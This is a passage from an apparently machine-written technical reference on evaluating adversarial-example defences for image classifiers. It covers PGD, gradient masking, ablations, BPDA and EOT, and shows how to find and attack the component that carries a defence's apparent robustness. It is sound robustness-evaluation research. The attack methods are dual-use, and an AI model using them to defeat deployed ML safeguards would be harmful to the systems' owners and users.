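# Finding and Attacking the Parts of an Adversarial Defence That Carry Its Robustness

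## What an adversarial defence is made of and what makes a part important

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the standard case, an attacker adjusts a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, but effective perturbations take little computation to find, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provably robust networks. Newer systems are still vulnerable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) fooled production vision-language models by using a standard attack on public ones.

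An adversarial defence is a change to a model, its training or the processing around it that is meant to keep the model's answers correct under attack. Many published defences combine several components, and often one or two account for most of the measured protection. An evaluator who finds those components can attack them and learn how much protection is left.

### Budgets, attacks and robust accuracy

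A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies how much the attacker may change the input. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and it is measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ0 norm limits the number of pixels that change. Researchers most often use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets each pixel value move by at most 8 in either direction on a scale of 0 to 255.

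Most of the defences discussed here are claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence itself.

For a classifier $f$, Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f,\varepsilon)=\Pr\big[f(X)=Y \text{ and } f(x')=f(X) \text{ for every } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } X\big].$$

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly and no permitted change alters the answer. Checking every permitted change exactly is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation, which makes it impractical for networks of useful size, so evaluators estimate upper and lower bounds instead. An attack gives an upper bound, because images whose adversarial examples it misses are still counted as robust. A certificate, which is a proof that no permitted change alters the answer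 for one image, contributes to a lower bound.

Occasionally the two bounds are close. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists a small verifiable network from 2020 with 32.24% provable robust accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Most defences have no certificate, and how close their reported robust accuracy is to the true value depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it.

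The standard attack is projected gradient descent, PGD. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i}L(x_i,y))\big).$$

Here $L$ is a loss that grows as the model's answer gets worse for the true class $y$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $B$ is the set of images within ε of the original. The projection $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ clips any value outside $B$ back to its edge.

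With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel whose clean value is 120 (in units of 1/255) can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If it is currently at 127 and its gradient is positive, the step takes it to 129 and the projection brings it back to 128. A second pixel, with a clean value of 60, is at 63 and has a gradient of −0.0004. It moves to 61, just as it would with a gradient of −40, because the step uses only the gradient's sign. A third pixel has a gradient of exactly zero, so it does not move.

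A component that turns gradients into zeros or noise can make PGD fail without removing a single adversarial example. This is called gradient masking.

### What has held up, and at what price

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. It looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big],$$

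with a few PGD steps standing in for the inner maximum and ordinary training doing the rest. It is the baseline against which any more elaborate defence has to justify itself. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, an ordinarily trained network classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0.0% under attack. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network of 2018 keeps 44.04%. The leading model, from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reaches 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still gives it first place.

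These numbers have held up under adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for one particular defence with knowledge of how it works. Reaching them takes far more computation than ordinary training. With $T$ attack steps per batch, training needs $T+1$ forward and backward passes where ordinary training needs one, though the finished model takes no extra computation to use (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times the normal computation. Their best model took 300 million synthetic images and over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, for a dataset of tiny pictures. Their scaling laws predict that accuracy under attack will plateau near 90%. They estimate that people reach about the same limit, because some of the altered images no longer match their labels.

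Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained models with normally trained models of the same or a related architecture. The mean loss in clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with a small ℓ2 budget to 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness either, because PGD only approximates the inner maximum and a better attack might find adversarial examples that PGD missed.

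Certified defences remove that doubt within their stated radius. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an input, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and returns the majority class. The larger the majority, the larger the perturbation that provably cannot change the result. However, the guarantee is probabilistic, and *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that it requires thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image. A variant in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) certifies almost ten times faster.

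Lipschitz-bounded networks don't need the sampling. They are built so that the rate at which their scores can change is at most a known constant $L$. A single forward pass therefore gives a safe radius under the ℓ2 norm, equal to the gap between the top two scores divided by $L\sqrt2$. Designers have to restrict every layer and then train for large gaps, or the certificates will be correct but too small to be useful.

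### A defence as a chain

Defences that go beyond adversarial training usually add something before, inside or after the classifier. It helps to write the whole as a chain:

$$D(x)=\begin{cases}\text{reject} & \text{if } d(x)>\tau,\\ \arg\max_k\,[h(g(p(x)))]_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A defence can have up to four parts, though few have all of them. The pre-processor $p$ transforms the input, the classifier $g$ turns the result into logits (one score per class), the post-processor $h$ combines or rescales those scores, and the detector $d$ rejects inputs whose suspicion score exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

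PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original input. By the chain rule that gradient is a product with one factor for each of $h$, $g$ and $p$:

$$\nabla_xL=J_p^{\top}J_g^{\top}J_h^{\top}\,\nabla_hL,$$

where each $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of one link. If a single factor is zero, the product is zero. One badly behaved component can therefore make a long chain look robust from end to end, however ordinary the rest of it is.

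Pre-processing can do honest work by wiping out part of a perturbation, as JPEG compression does when it discards fine detail. But JPEG also rounds, and a rounding function has a zero derivative almost everywhere. Cropping and rescaling, by contrast, are differentiable and leave the attacker's gradient intact, as Mucsányi and colleagues note. Random pre-processing causes a different difficulty, since a gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next. (Attackers have standard tools for both: BPDA substitutes a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass, and EOT averages gradients over many draws.)

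Training can push the classifier's decision boundary away from the data, which gives real protection. A designer can also give the classifier an activation function with so many jumps that the gradient at one point does not predict how the output changes a tiny step away. Post-processing can ruin gradients by accident. For example, log(exp(y)) equals y mathematically but produces unstable gradients in floating-point arithmetic.

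If a defence includes a detector, the attacker's input has to fool the classifier and also stay below the detector's threshold, within the same perturbation budget. The obvious approach is to add a loss term for each condition, but such sums are hard to optimise because one term may dominate, or two terms may push the same pixels in opposite directions. Detectors also reject some clean inputs, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate.

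### Attacking a part, judging the whole

The advice to look for the decisive component comes from Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They took thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, choosing only one where two rested on the same idea. Nearly all had already faced some adaptive attack from their own authors. For each defence, they read the paper for reasons the original evaluation might have fallen short, studied the source code, formed hypotheses, and built an attack that they revised as results came in. They substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. All but one of the defence teams replied, and all who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

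No single attack would have sufficed, but some habits recurred, and Tramèr and colleagues distilled them into a general rule, to keep attacks simple, and six themes:

- attack the full defence, or a function close to it;
- "identify and target important defense parts";
- choose an objective that makes the attack easier, for instance by aiming at one wrong class at a time;
- make sure that a higher loss really means a more successful attack;
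- try different optimisation methods, including ones that need no gradients;
- use a strong adaptive attack when combining a defence with adversarial training.

They base the second theme on the reasoning that a complex defence often fails as soon as one or two of its components do, and that an attack on only those components is simpler, stronger and easier to optimise. They assign this theme to six of the thirteen defences: a generative classifier, a Fourier-based pre-processor, an ensemble built on error-correcting codes, a mixed-precision ensemble called EMPIR, the image-reconstruction defence ME-Net, and a detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*.

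The first two themes are compatible because they apply to different stages of the work. An attacker may use any surrogate (a simplified copy of the defence with a component removed, smoothed or held fixed) to construct an adversarial example. The evaluator must then run that example through the complete defence, with every component and all its randomness restored, before counting it as a success. Tramèr and colleagues mark both themes for four defences: the Fourier pre-processor, the error-correcting codes, ME-Net and the *Weakness* detector.

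An attack through a surrogate gives stronger evidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An example that fools the real defence is a valid adversarial example however the attacker found it, but a failure may only mean that the surrogate was a poor copy. Tramèr and colleagues warn that even networks with identical architectures can differ widely internally when their training starts from different random weights, and that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A surrogate is most useful when it is nearly the same model as the defence, with the obstacle to optimisation removed.

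### Real and apparent importance

From here on, a part of a defence is important if removing, replacing or evading it is enough to make most of the defence's reported robustness disappear. Some important parts protect the model, while others only make it look more robust than it is. Adversarially trained weights protect the model, so replacing them with ordinary weights reduces robust accuracy to about zero. A component that masks gradients only affects the measurement, so an evaluator can lower the measured robust accuracy by changing how the attack computes its steps, without changing the defended model.

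A simple difference helps to keep these apart. For a defence $D$ and a part $c$, let

$$I(c)=R^*(D)-R^*(D\setminus c),$$

where $R^*$ is robust accuracy under the best attack known for that particular model and $D\setminus c$ is the defence without the part. This is the present reference's own formalisation, and Tramèr and colleagues give no such formula. Computing the same difference under one fixed, standard attack gives the part's apparent importance.

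RobustBench has the necessary numbers for a few models. It scores every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, and records a lower figure where someone has found a stronger attack. Three of its CIFAR-10 entries add a component to an already robust network that RobustBench also scores without the addition. Two of them use MeanSparse, which replaces small variations in a network's internal features with their mean, and the third inserts a neural ODE block, a layer that solves a differential equation. The CIFAR-100 list has another MeanSparse model.

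| Part and base network | AutoAttack: base → with part | Apparent importance | Best known attack: base → with part | Importance $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 → 75.28 | +1.57 | 73.71 → 73.10 | −0.61 |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 → 72.08 | +1.01 | 71.07 → 68.94 | −2.13 |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67 → 44.78 | +2.11 | 42.66 → 42.25 | −0.41 |
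| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.58 → 71.28 | +4.70 | 66.56 → 64.20 | −2.36 |

In all four rows the gain vanishes under the better attack. For MeanSparse that attack was a PGD variant with BPDA. For the ODE block, it was enough to compute adversarial examples on the base network and transfer them to the defended one, which makes the base network a surrogate in the sense above. The choice of column affects the ranking. Bunzel uses only AutoAttack scores and names the first MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, but under the best known attack that model is less robust than its own base. The small negative values are weaker evidence, because a difference of 0.61 points is 61 images out of 10,000 and the base networks may not have been attacked as hard.

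The measure's main weakness is that every $R^*$ overstates the true robust accuracy by some unknown amount $e$, so the measured importance equals the true importance plus $e(D)-e(D\setminus c)$. The errors cancel if they are equal. But a part that masks gradients raises $e(D)$ without changing $e(D\setminus c)$, so the measured importance includes the whole increase as if it were robustness. AutoAttack overstated robust accuracy by at least 7.08 points with the ODE block in place and by a known 0.02 points without it.

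Even with a perfect attack, removing one part at a time can give misleading importance scores when parts interact. Suppose a defence has two components, and either one alone keeps robust accuracy at 50%, but removing both drops it to 0%. Removing one changes nothing, so each scores zero, even though together they provide all the robustness. If the defence instead needs both components to reach 50%, each scores 50, and the scores add up to twice the actual robustness. An evaluator who suspects either pattern has to remove parts together as well as one at a time.

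One part of a defence can also weaken another. Tramèr and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network that used the k-winners-take-all activation and reduced its accuracy under attack from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. An adversarially trained ME-Net fell to 32%, while the same architecture with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%. They suggest that ME-Net did worse probably because the attack used during training was too weak against the added component, so the network was never trained on the worst cases.

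Even "without the part" is ambiguous. An evaluator can bypass a pre-processor at test time or retrain the classifier without it, and the results may differ considerably. If the pre-processor is only bypassed, the classifier may retain something useful it learnt from the transformed images. It may also do badly on untransformed images for reasons unrelated to any attack. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so an ablation that omits the clean figures can make an irrelevant part look essential.

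## How evaluators trace robustness to a component

A component can look important merely because it interferes with the attack, so evaluators try to find out why the reported attack failed before they measure any component's importance. They usually read the paper and the code, repeat the reported attack, look for results that should be impossible, identify a suspect component, and test their suspicion by ablation (removing or fixing one component at a time).

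### Reading the code and repeating the attack

The code for an evaluation sometimes differs from the paper's description. Tramèr and colleagues found this with Mixup Inference, a defence that blends each input with randomly chosen images and averages the resulting logits. The paper's main text describes an adaptive attack that averages several finished adversarial examples, while the appendix describes a single PGD run that averages gradients over many blends. The code used the first attack, which is weaker because an average of failed perturbations is unlikely to succeed. When Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the whole blending step, accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the base network without blending.

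Released code also saves evaluators a lot of work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) mentions that the evaluators of one group of 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

The evaluator then runs the attack from the defence's paper with the same settings. If the accuracy matches the published figure, the model, data and budget are probably the same, and any later drop comes from whatever the evaluator changed. The evaluator also needs to check the attack software. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found that PGD in the four most-used attack libraries returned the last point of its search even when an earlier point had already fooled the model. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents AttackBench, which ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks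 under standardised conditions.

Sometimes a defence appears robust only because it was tested with weak attacks. No component is obstructing the attacker, so evaluators have nothing to ablate. Ensemble Diversity, a defence that trains several networks to differ in the scores they give to wrong classes, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues noticed two odd results in the paper. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble seemed to beat a state-of-the-art adversarially trained model, by 30.4% to 27.8%. PGD also did worse than a nearly identical attack that starts from the clean image instead of a random point. Both results suggested that the attacks had stopped too early, and the paper had used only ten steps. Accuracy fell to 26% when Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250 steps. Restarts and a different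 kind of attack reduced it to zero.

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps as a quick test of whether an attack has converged. If the attack then succeeds more often, it had not converged.

### Five signs of gradient masking

If a longer attack doesn't help, the gradients themselves may be at fault. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, listed five signs of this:

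- A one-step attack beats an iterative attack. The iterative attack has all the freedom of the single step and more, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local optimum.
- A black-box attack, which sees only the model's outputs, beats a white-box attack. A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows, so the extra information must be misleading the search.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds on fewer than 100% of images. Such an attacker could simply swap the image for one from another class, so no classifier can resist.
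- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points per image, finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none. The examples exist, and the gradients did not lead to them.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate. Every perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one.

In each case, an attacker with more freedom, information or guidance does no better than one with less. This suggests that the search is faulty, however robust the model is.

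Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partially. One of the two exceptions was the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, who had already tested for all five signs of obfuscated gradients.

Some refinements make the signs easier to spot. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks image by image, because a black-box attack can succeed on images where the white-box attack fails even if its average is lower. They also note that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, lets an attacker turn any image into plain grey, so accuracy above chance at that budget is impossible. (A defence built on error-correcting codes had nearly 40% there, and its authors read the curve as evidence against masking.)

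The signs show that something is wrong with the search, but not which component is responsible. The gradients are more informative. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gradient problem, each with a different likely source. A gradient that is missing, zero or plainly wrong suggests a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability. A gradient that changes when the evaluator repeats the calculation on the same input means the defence contains randomness. A gradient that vanishes or explodes often comes from a component that runs a network many times in a loop.

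Apparent robustness may come from something that is not part of a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in two networks trained on voting data, and a third network on which the attack's success did not rise steadily with the budget. The trained models were often completely certain of one of two classes, and the paper traces the fault to floating-point arithmetic. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the vector of correct ones. If the two logits are 60 and −50, the smaller probability is about $e^{-110}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The prediction becomes [1, 0], so if the first class is correct, the gradient is [0, 0]. A modified loss that works on the logits directly overcame the problem.

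### Why passing all five signs does not clear a defence

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might not cover every case of masking. Developers of later defences nevertheless began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) presented a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), which adds random noise of a learned strength to a network's weights or activations, showed none of the five signs.

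Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without PNI. Under ten-step PGD with a budget of 4/255, the plain network kept 50.94% accuracy and a version with noise in its weights kept 60.60%, so the noise appeared to add 9.66 points. When they used EOT with 25 draws of the noise at each step, the noisy network fell to 44.50%, which is 6.44 points below the plain network. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy models they tested, including six based on a transformer.

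They took the clean checklist from PNI's original 2019 evaluation, so strictly speaking, one network passed and a different one failed. This probably matters little, given 16 reversals out of 16. The signs were probably missing because noise weakens all the attacks on the list without changing their order. Carlini and colleagues had already observed that the models that defeated gradient-free attacks were most often randomised, and defeating those attacks would stop a black-box attack from outperforming a white-box one.

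Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, and warn that even the longer list may miss cases. Training settings can also mask gradients. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, does so at certain batch sizes, learning rates and loss weights. Talluri's screening tool was right about 92% of the configurations it flagged, but that figure doesn't measure how many masked models it missed.

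### Indicators of attack failure

The five signs compare the final results of different attacks. Pintor and colleagues instead monitor a single attack while it runs. They define six indicators, each with a remedy:

| Failure | When the indicator fires | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, over 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | EOT |
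| Discarded success | The last point fails, but an earlier point fooled the model | Return the best point found |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a larger step size |
| Poor surrogate | The example fools the surrogate but not the full defence | Include every component in the attack |
| Dead end | An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails | Change the loss |

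An evaluator checks for missing gradients and an unstable loss on a few images before running the full attack, since either problem would make the run useless. After the run, the evaluator checks for discarded successes, unfinished searches and poor surrogates. If the attack is still failing and no check has found a problem, the evaluator runs the unlimited attack.

Pintor and colleagues tried this on seven defences, most of which other researchers had already broken, using 100 test images for each. After they repaired the attacks, every defence had 9% accuracy or less. Defensive distillation, which trains a network to give extremely confident outputs, went from 95% to 1% once the attack used logits instead of probabilities. A JPEG-compression defence went from 74% to 1%. Its original evaluators had used the undefended network as a surrogate to compute adversarial examples, and most of those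 that fooled the surrogate failed on the real defence, which pointed to the component the surrogate lacked. As a control, the team attacked an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, which had 0% and 48% robust accuracy, and neither triggered an indicator.

The dead-end indicator may raise false alarms, however. It fired for all six of the recent robust classifiers that Pintor and colleagues examined, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong. The indicator counts as positive if an unlimited attack fails on just one of ten images, and for five of the six models the attack failed on two to five. These failures show that the loss has dead ends, but not that adversarial examples exist within 8/255 for the images that survived. A negative result on all six indicators doesn't prove robustness either. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing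 their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs.

### Planting an adversarial example that must exist

Carlini and colleagues had advised anyone with a new attack to try it on a deliberately broken model. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this into a standard procedure, the binarization test. It modifies the defended network so that every image certainly has an adversarial example, then measures how often the original attack finds one. For each test image, the evaluator does the following:

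1. Sample many points inside the perturbation budget (999 in most of the experiments) and usually one point on its edge.
2. Pass the clean image and all the samples through the network up to its last layer, and keep the resulting features.
3. Train a new linear last layer that puts the clean image and the interior points in class 0 and the edge point in class 1. Skip the image if the layer cannot separate them perfectly.
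4. Attach the new layer to the original feature layers, which stay unchanged. The edge point is now an adversarial example within the budget.
5. Run the original attack on this two-class network and record whether it finds any point in class 1.

The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. An attack can score highly just because the target is easy to hit, so the evaluator also runs a random search with a similar number of tries. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a hard version of the test, in which the class boundary lies very close to the planted point, and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If random search then does about as well, the attack's score is not evidence that it is strong.

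Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven failed. The lowest score they describe belongs to a 2021 defence by Sarkar and colleagues, which nobody had broken before. The original attack on it scored 0.04, meaning it missed the planted example in 96% of cases. The code mishandled batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations using stored averages. It let those averages change during the attack, so the model changed too. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the averages and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The score rose to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

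The two evaluations that passed the test were also flawed, making them false positives. The attack on EMPIR tried to move each image away from the class the model had predicted instead of the true class, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The two-class network always classifies the clean image correctly, so the test could not reveal this mistake. In the evaluation of a defence by Zhang and Wang, the planted example was too easy to find. Random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the task harder.

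A detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted example has to get past the detector. But a detector tuned to the original task may reject almost nothing in the new one, so an attack that doesn't account for the detector could still pass. The inverted version therefore requires an example that the detector rejects. The original attack on ML-LOO, a detector based on feature attributions, scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions because it targeted only the classifier. An attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

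A low score is good evidence that an attack is too weak, but it doesn't show why. Something in the unchanged feature layers may be blocking the gradient, or the attack may have a bug, as the attack on Sarkar and colleagues' defence did. Repeating the test with a suspected layer replaced would help show which is the cause. The test could miss an obstacle in the original last layer, because the evaluator has replaced that layer. Four of the improved attacks that broke defences in the study failed the test, so an attack that fails can still be effective.

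A more recent method also plants examples, but uses them to find a model's worst cases. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, give a small share of training images a wrong label, train the defended model on them, and then measure how often a small perturbation restores the original label. With Madry-style adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 1% of the labels changed, PGD restored the original label on 91.10% of the images whose wrong label the model had learnt, while ordinary attacks succeeded on 36.82% of images. The gap is hard to interpret as a hidden weakness, because Jung and Szyller chose images close to a class boundary and the perturbation only had to push each one back towards its true class. The method also can't show whether the attack was strong enough or which component is responsible.

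### Checking a single component

Once an evaluator suspects a particular component, a few inexpensive checks can support or weaken the suspicion.

The most direct is to compare the computed gradient with the measured slope of the loss. For a direction $v$ of length 1 and a small step $\eta$, the two sides of

$$v^{\top}\nabla_xL(x)\approx\frac{L(x+\eta v)-L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}$$

should nearly agree. Suppose a component rounds a number to one decimal place, and the input is 0.52. The computed gradient is zero. With η = 0.001, both neighbours round to 0.5 and the measured slope is zero as well, so the component appears to pass. With η = 0.1, the neighbours round to 0.6 and 0.4, and the slope is 1. The evaluator has to try several step sizes, including some comparable to the attack's own steps. A randomised component must also use the same random draw on both sides. Otherwise a chance difference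 of 0.01 in the loss, divided by 2η with η = 0.0001, looks like a slope of 50.

*DRIFT* (2025) includes this check for a defence based on randomised filtering. Using three step sizes and ten random directions per ImageNet image, it reports a mismatch of about 0.001 to 0.01, with a median gradient length of 1.67, and takes this as evidence against masking. But a standard 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the slope in a random direction is typically about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. A mismatch of 0.01 would therefore be excellent as a relative error, but larger than the slope itself as an absolute error. *DRIFT* also computes the gradient with BPDA and EOT, so even a good match would be evidence that the attack's gradients are accurate, not that the defence's own are.

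To test a randomised component, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing a single random draw, which should let the attack succeed. If it still fails, randomness isn't the main obstacle, or the attack has a bug. Once the attack works, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and watch the success rate fall.

A similar check is to attack the classifier with all the added components removed. If the attack still fails, the attack may be faulty, or an ordinary layer may be blocking it. Training may also have made the classifier itself robust. Tramèr and colleagues found that this had happened to a modest extent with ME-Net.

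When a defence adds several terms to score each class, the evaluator can plot each term separately for the true class and for the others. Only differences between classes affect the classification. If one term is 5.1 for the true class and 5.0 for its closest rival, and another is −0.1 and −9.0, then the second term decides the classification and is the natural target. For a detector, it is useful to compare each term on clean and adversarial inputs.

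Comparing the gradients of separate terms can also show which term is harder to attack. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measures the angle between the gradient that fools the classifier and the gradients that lower each of two detection scores, RT and LT. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the gradients were close to perpendicular, with median cosines of −0.03 for RT and −0.07 for LT. On images that PGD had altered enough to fool the classifier, the cosine for RT was −0.76, and it was negative for 99.8% of the images. The cosine for LT was 0.09. RT is therefore more likely than LT to obstruct an attack on the whole defence. This measurement is local, though, and an attack that took a different route from the start might avoid the conflict between fooling the classifier and lowering RT.

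### Reading an ablation table

An ablation can now test the hypothesis. In an invented example, a defence blurs an image, rounds each pixel to one of eight values, crops the image at random and passes it to an ordinarily trained classifier. The numbers below are also invented and are percentages of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Every attack uses PGD with 100 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255, with EOT wherever the random crop is present.

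| Version of the defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full defence | 90 | 86 |
| Without blur | 91 | 85 |
| Without random crop | 91 | 87 |
| Without rounding | 92 | 3 |
| Classifier with rounding only | 93 | 84 |
| Classifier alone | 94 | 0 |
| Full defence, with BPDA for the rounding | 90 | 2 |

Removing the rounding lowers accuracy under attack by 83 points, while removing the blur or the crop changes it by one. Clean accuracy barely changes, so the drop isn't caused by the classifier handling unfamiliar images poorly. In the rounding-only row, rounding produces almost the whole effect by itself, so the effect depends little on interactions with the other parts. The attack also works on the classifier alone, which rules out a general bug in the attack.

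These results show that the rounding stopped PGD, but not whether it protected the model. In the last row, with the defence intact and BPDA in the attack, accuracy falls to 2%, so the rounding was not protecting the model. Under the best attack on each version, the rounding's importance is 2 − 3 = −1 point, or ten images. If accuracy in the last row had been 60%, the rounding might have been giving real protection, or BPDA's stand-in for it might have been a poor match. The evaluator would have had to try other stand-ins before deciding. Evaluators can also automate the removal of layers, but they still have to interpret changes in accuracy in the same way.

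Real ablations rarely give clear results. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026) reports one for a quantum attention model, averaged over ten random seeds. Removing a component called EBG lowers accuracy at an attack budget of 0.075 from 0.300 to 0.225, but the standard deviation across seeds is about 0.13, so the averages alone are weak evidence that EBG matters. Removing another component, FGQA, leaves the mean and standard deviation unchanged at all five budgets. When results are identical, an evaluator should first check that the component was switched off. FGQA probably was, because the attack's loss followed a steady path in nine of ten seeds with it and in eight without it.

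The authors also apply four masking checks to every row, and failing any one of them blocks a claim of robustness. PGD must succeed with a very large budget, match or beat a gradient-free attack, beat a random perturbation, and reach a loss that never falls as the budget grows. All 50 rows passed, although the authors checked only one example for each seed and condition. The loss check could not have failed, because they carry every perturbation found at a small budget over to the larger ones. When they ran the attack separately at each budget, the loss rose steadily in only 35 of 40 distinct cases.

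## Input transformations that block or randomise the gradient

Athalye and colleagues successfully attacked five ICLR 2018 defences that, like the rounding step in the invented defence, change the image before it reaches the classifier. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN rebuild the image with a generative model. The other three make simpler changes. One cleans images with five different transformations, another turns every pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, and the third resizes and pads images at random. The attacks on these simpler defences used two techniques, BPDA for components without a useful gradient and EOT for random ones. Evaluators still use both, though later work has found where each falls short.

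### Five ways to clean an image

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, wanted to erase the perturbation before the image reached the classifier. They tested:

- cropping and rescaling, which takes 30 random 90-by-90 crops from a 224-by-224 image, enlarges each one and averages the predictions;
- bit-depth reduction to 3 bits, which leaves eight possible levels for each colour value;
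- JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100;
- total variance minimisation, which discards about half the pixel values at random and solves for the smoothest image that fits the rest;
- image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from 5-by-5 patches of clean images, using a database of a million patches.

Ordinary gradients fail on these transformations for different reasons. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG involve rounding, which sets the gradient to zero. Quilting chooses patches from a list, and that choice has no derivative. Total variance minimisation solves an optimisation problem over a random set of pixels. Cropping is differentiable, but the attacker doesn't know which crops the defence will draw.

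Guo and colleagues considered these obstacles an advantage. They dismissed median filtering as a weak defence because an attacker can backpropagate through it, and concluded that a strong transformation should be non-differentiable and randomised. Their experiments could not test this, because the attacker sometimes knew the network's weights but never knew about the transformation. Under those conditions, a ResNet-50 with no retraining kept 40–60% accuracy with cropping, and 30–40% with total variance minimisation or quilting. Its accuracy on clean, untransformed images was 76%.

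### BPDA: a stand-in on the way back

Let $\ell(z)$ be the classifier's loss when it receives the image $z$, and let $p$ be the transformation. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\,\ell(p(x))=J_p(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z\ell(z)\big|_{z=p(x)}.$$

With rounding, $J_p$ is zero, and so is the product. The second factor is still perfectly good, however, since it is the gradient of an ordinary network at the transformed image. A transformation of this kind also has to leave the picture recognisable, so $p(x)\approx x$. The function that returns its input unchanged, the identity, has the identity matrix as its derivative. If the attacker substitutes that matrix for $J_p$, what remains is

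$$\nabla_x\,\ell(p(x))\approx\nabla_z\ell(z)\big|_{z=p(x)}.$$

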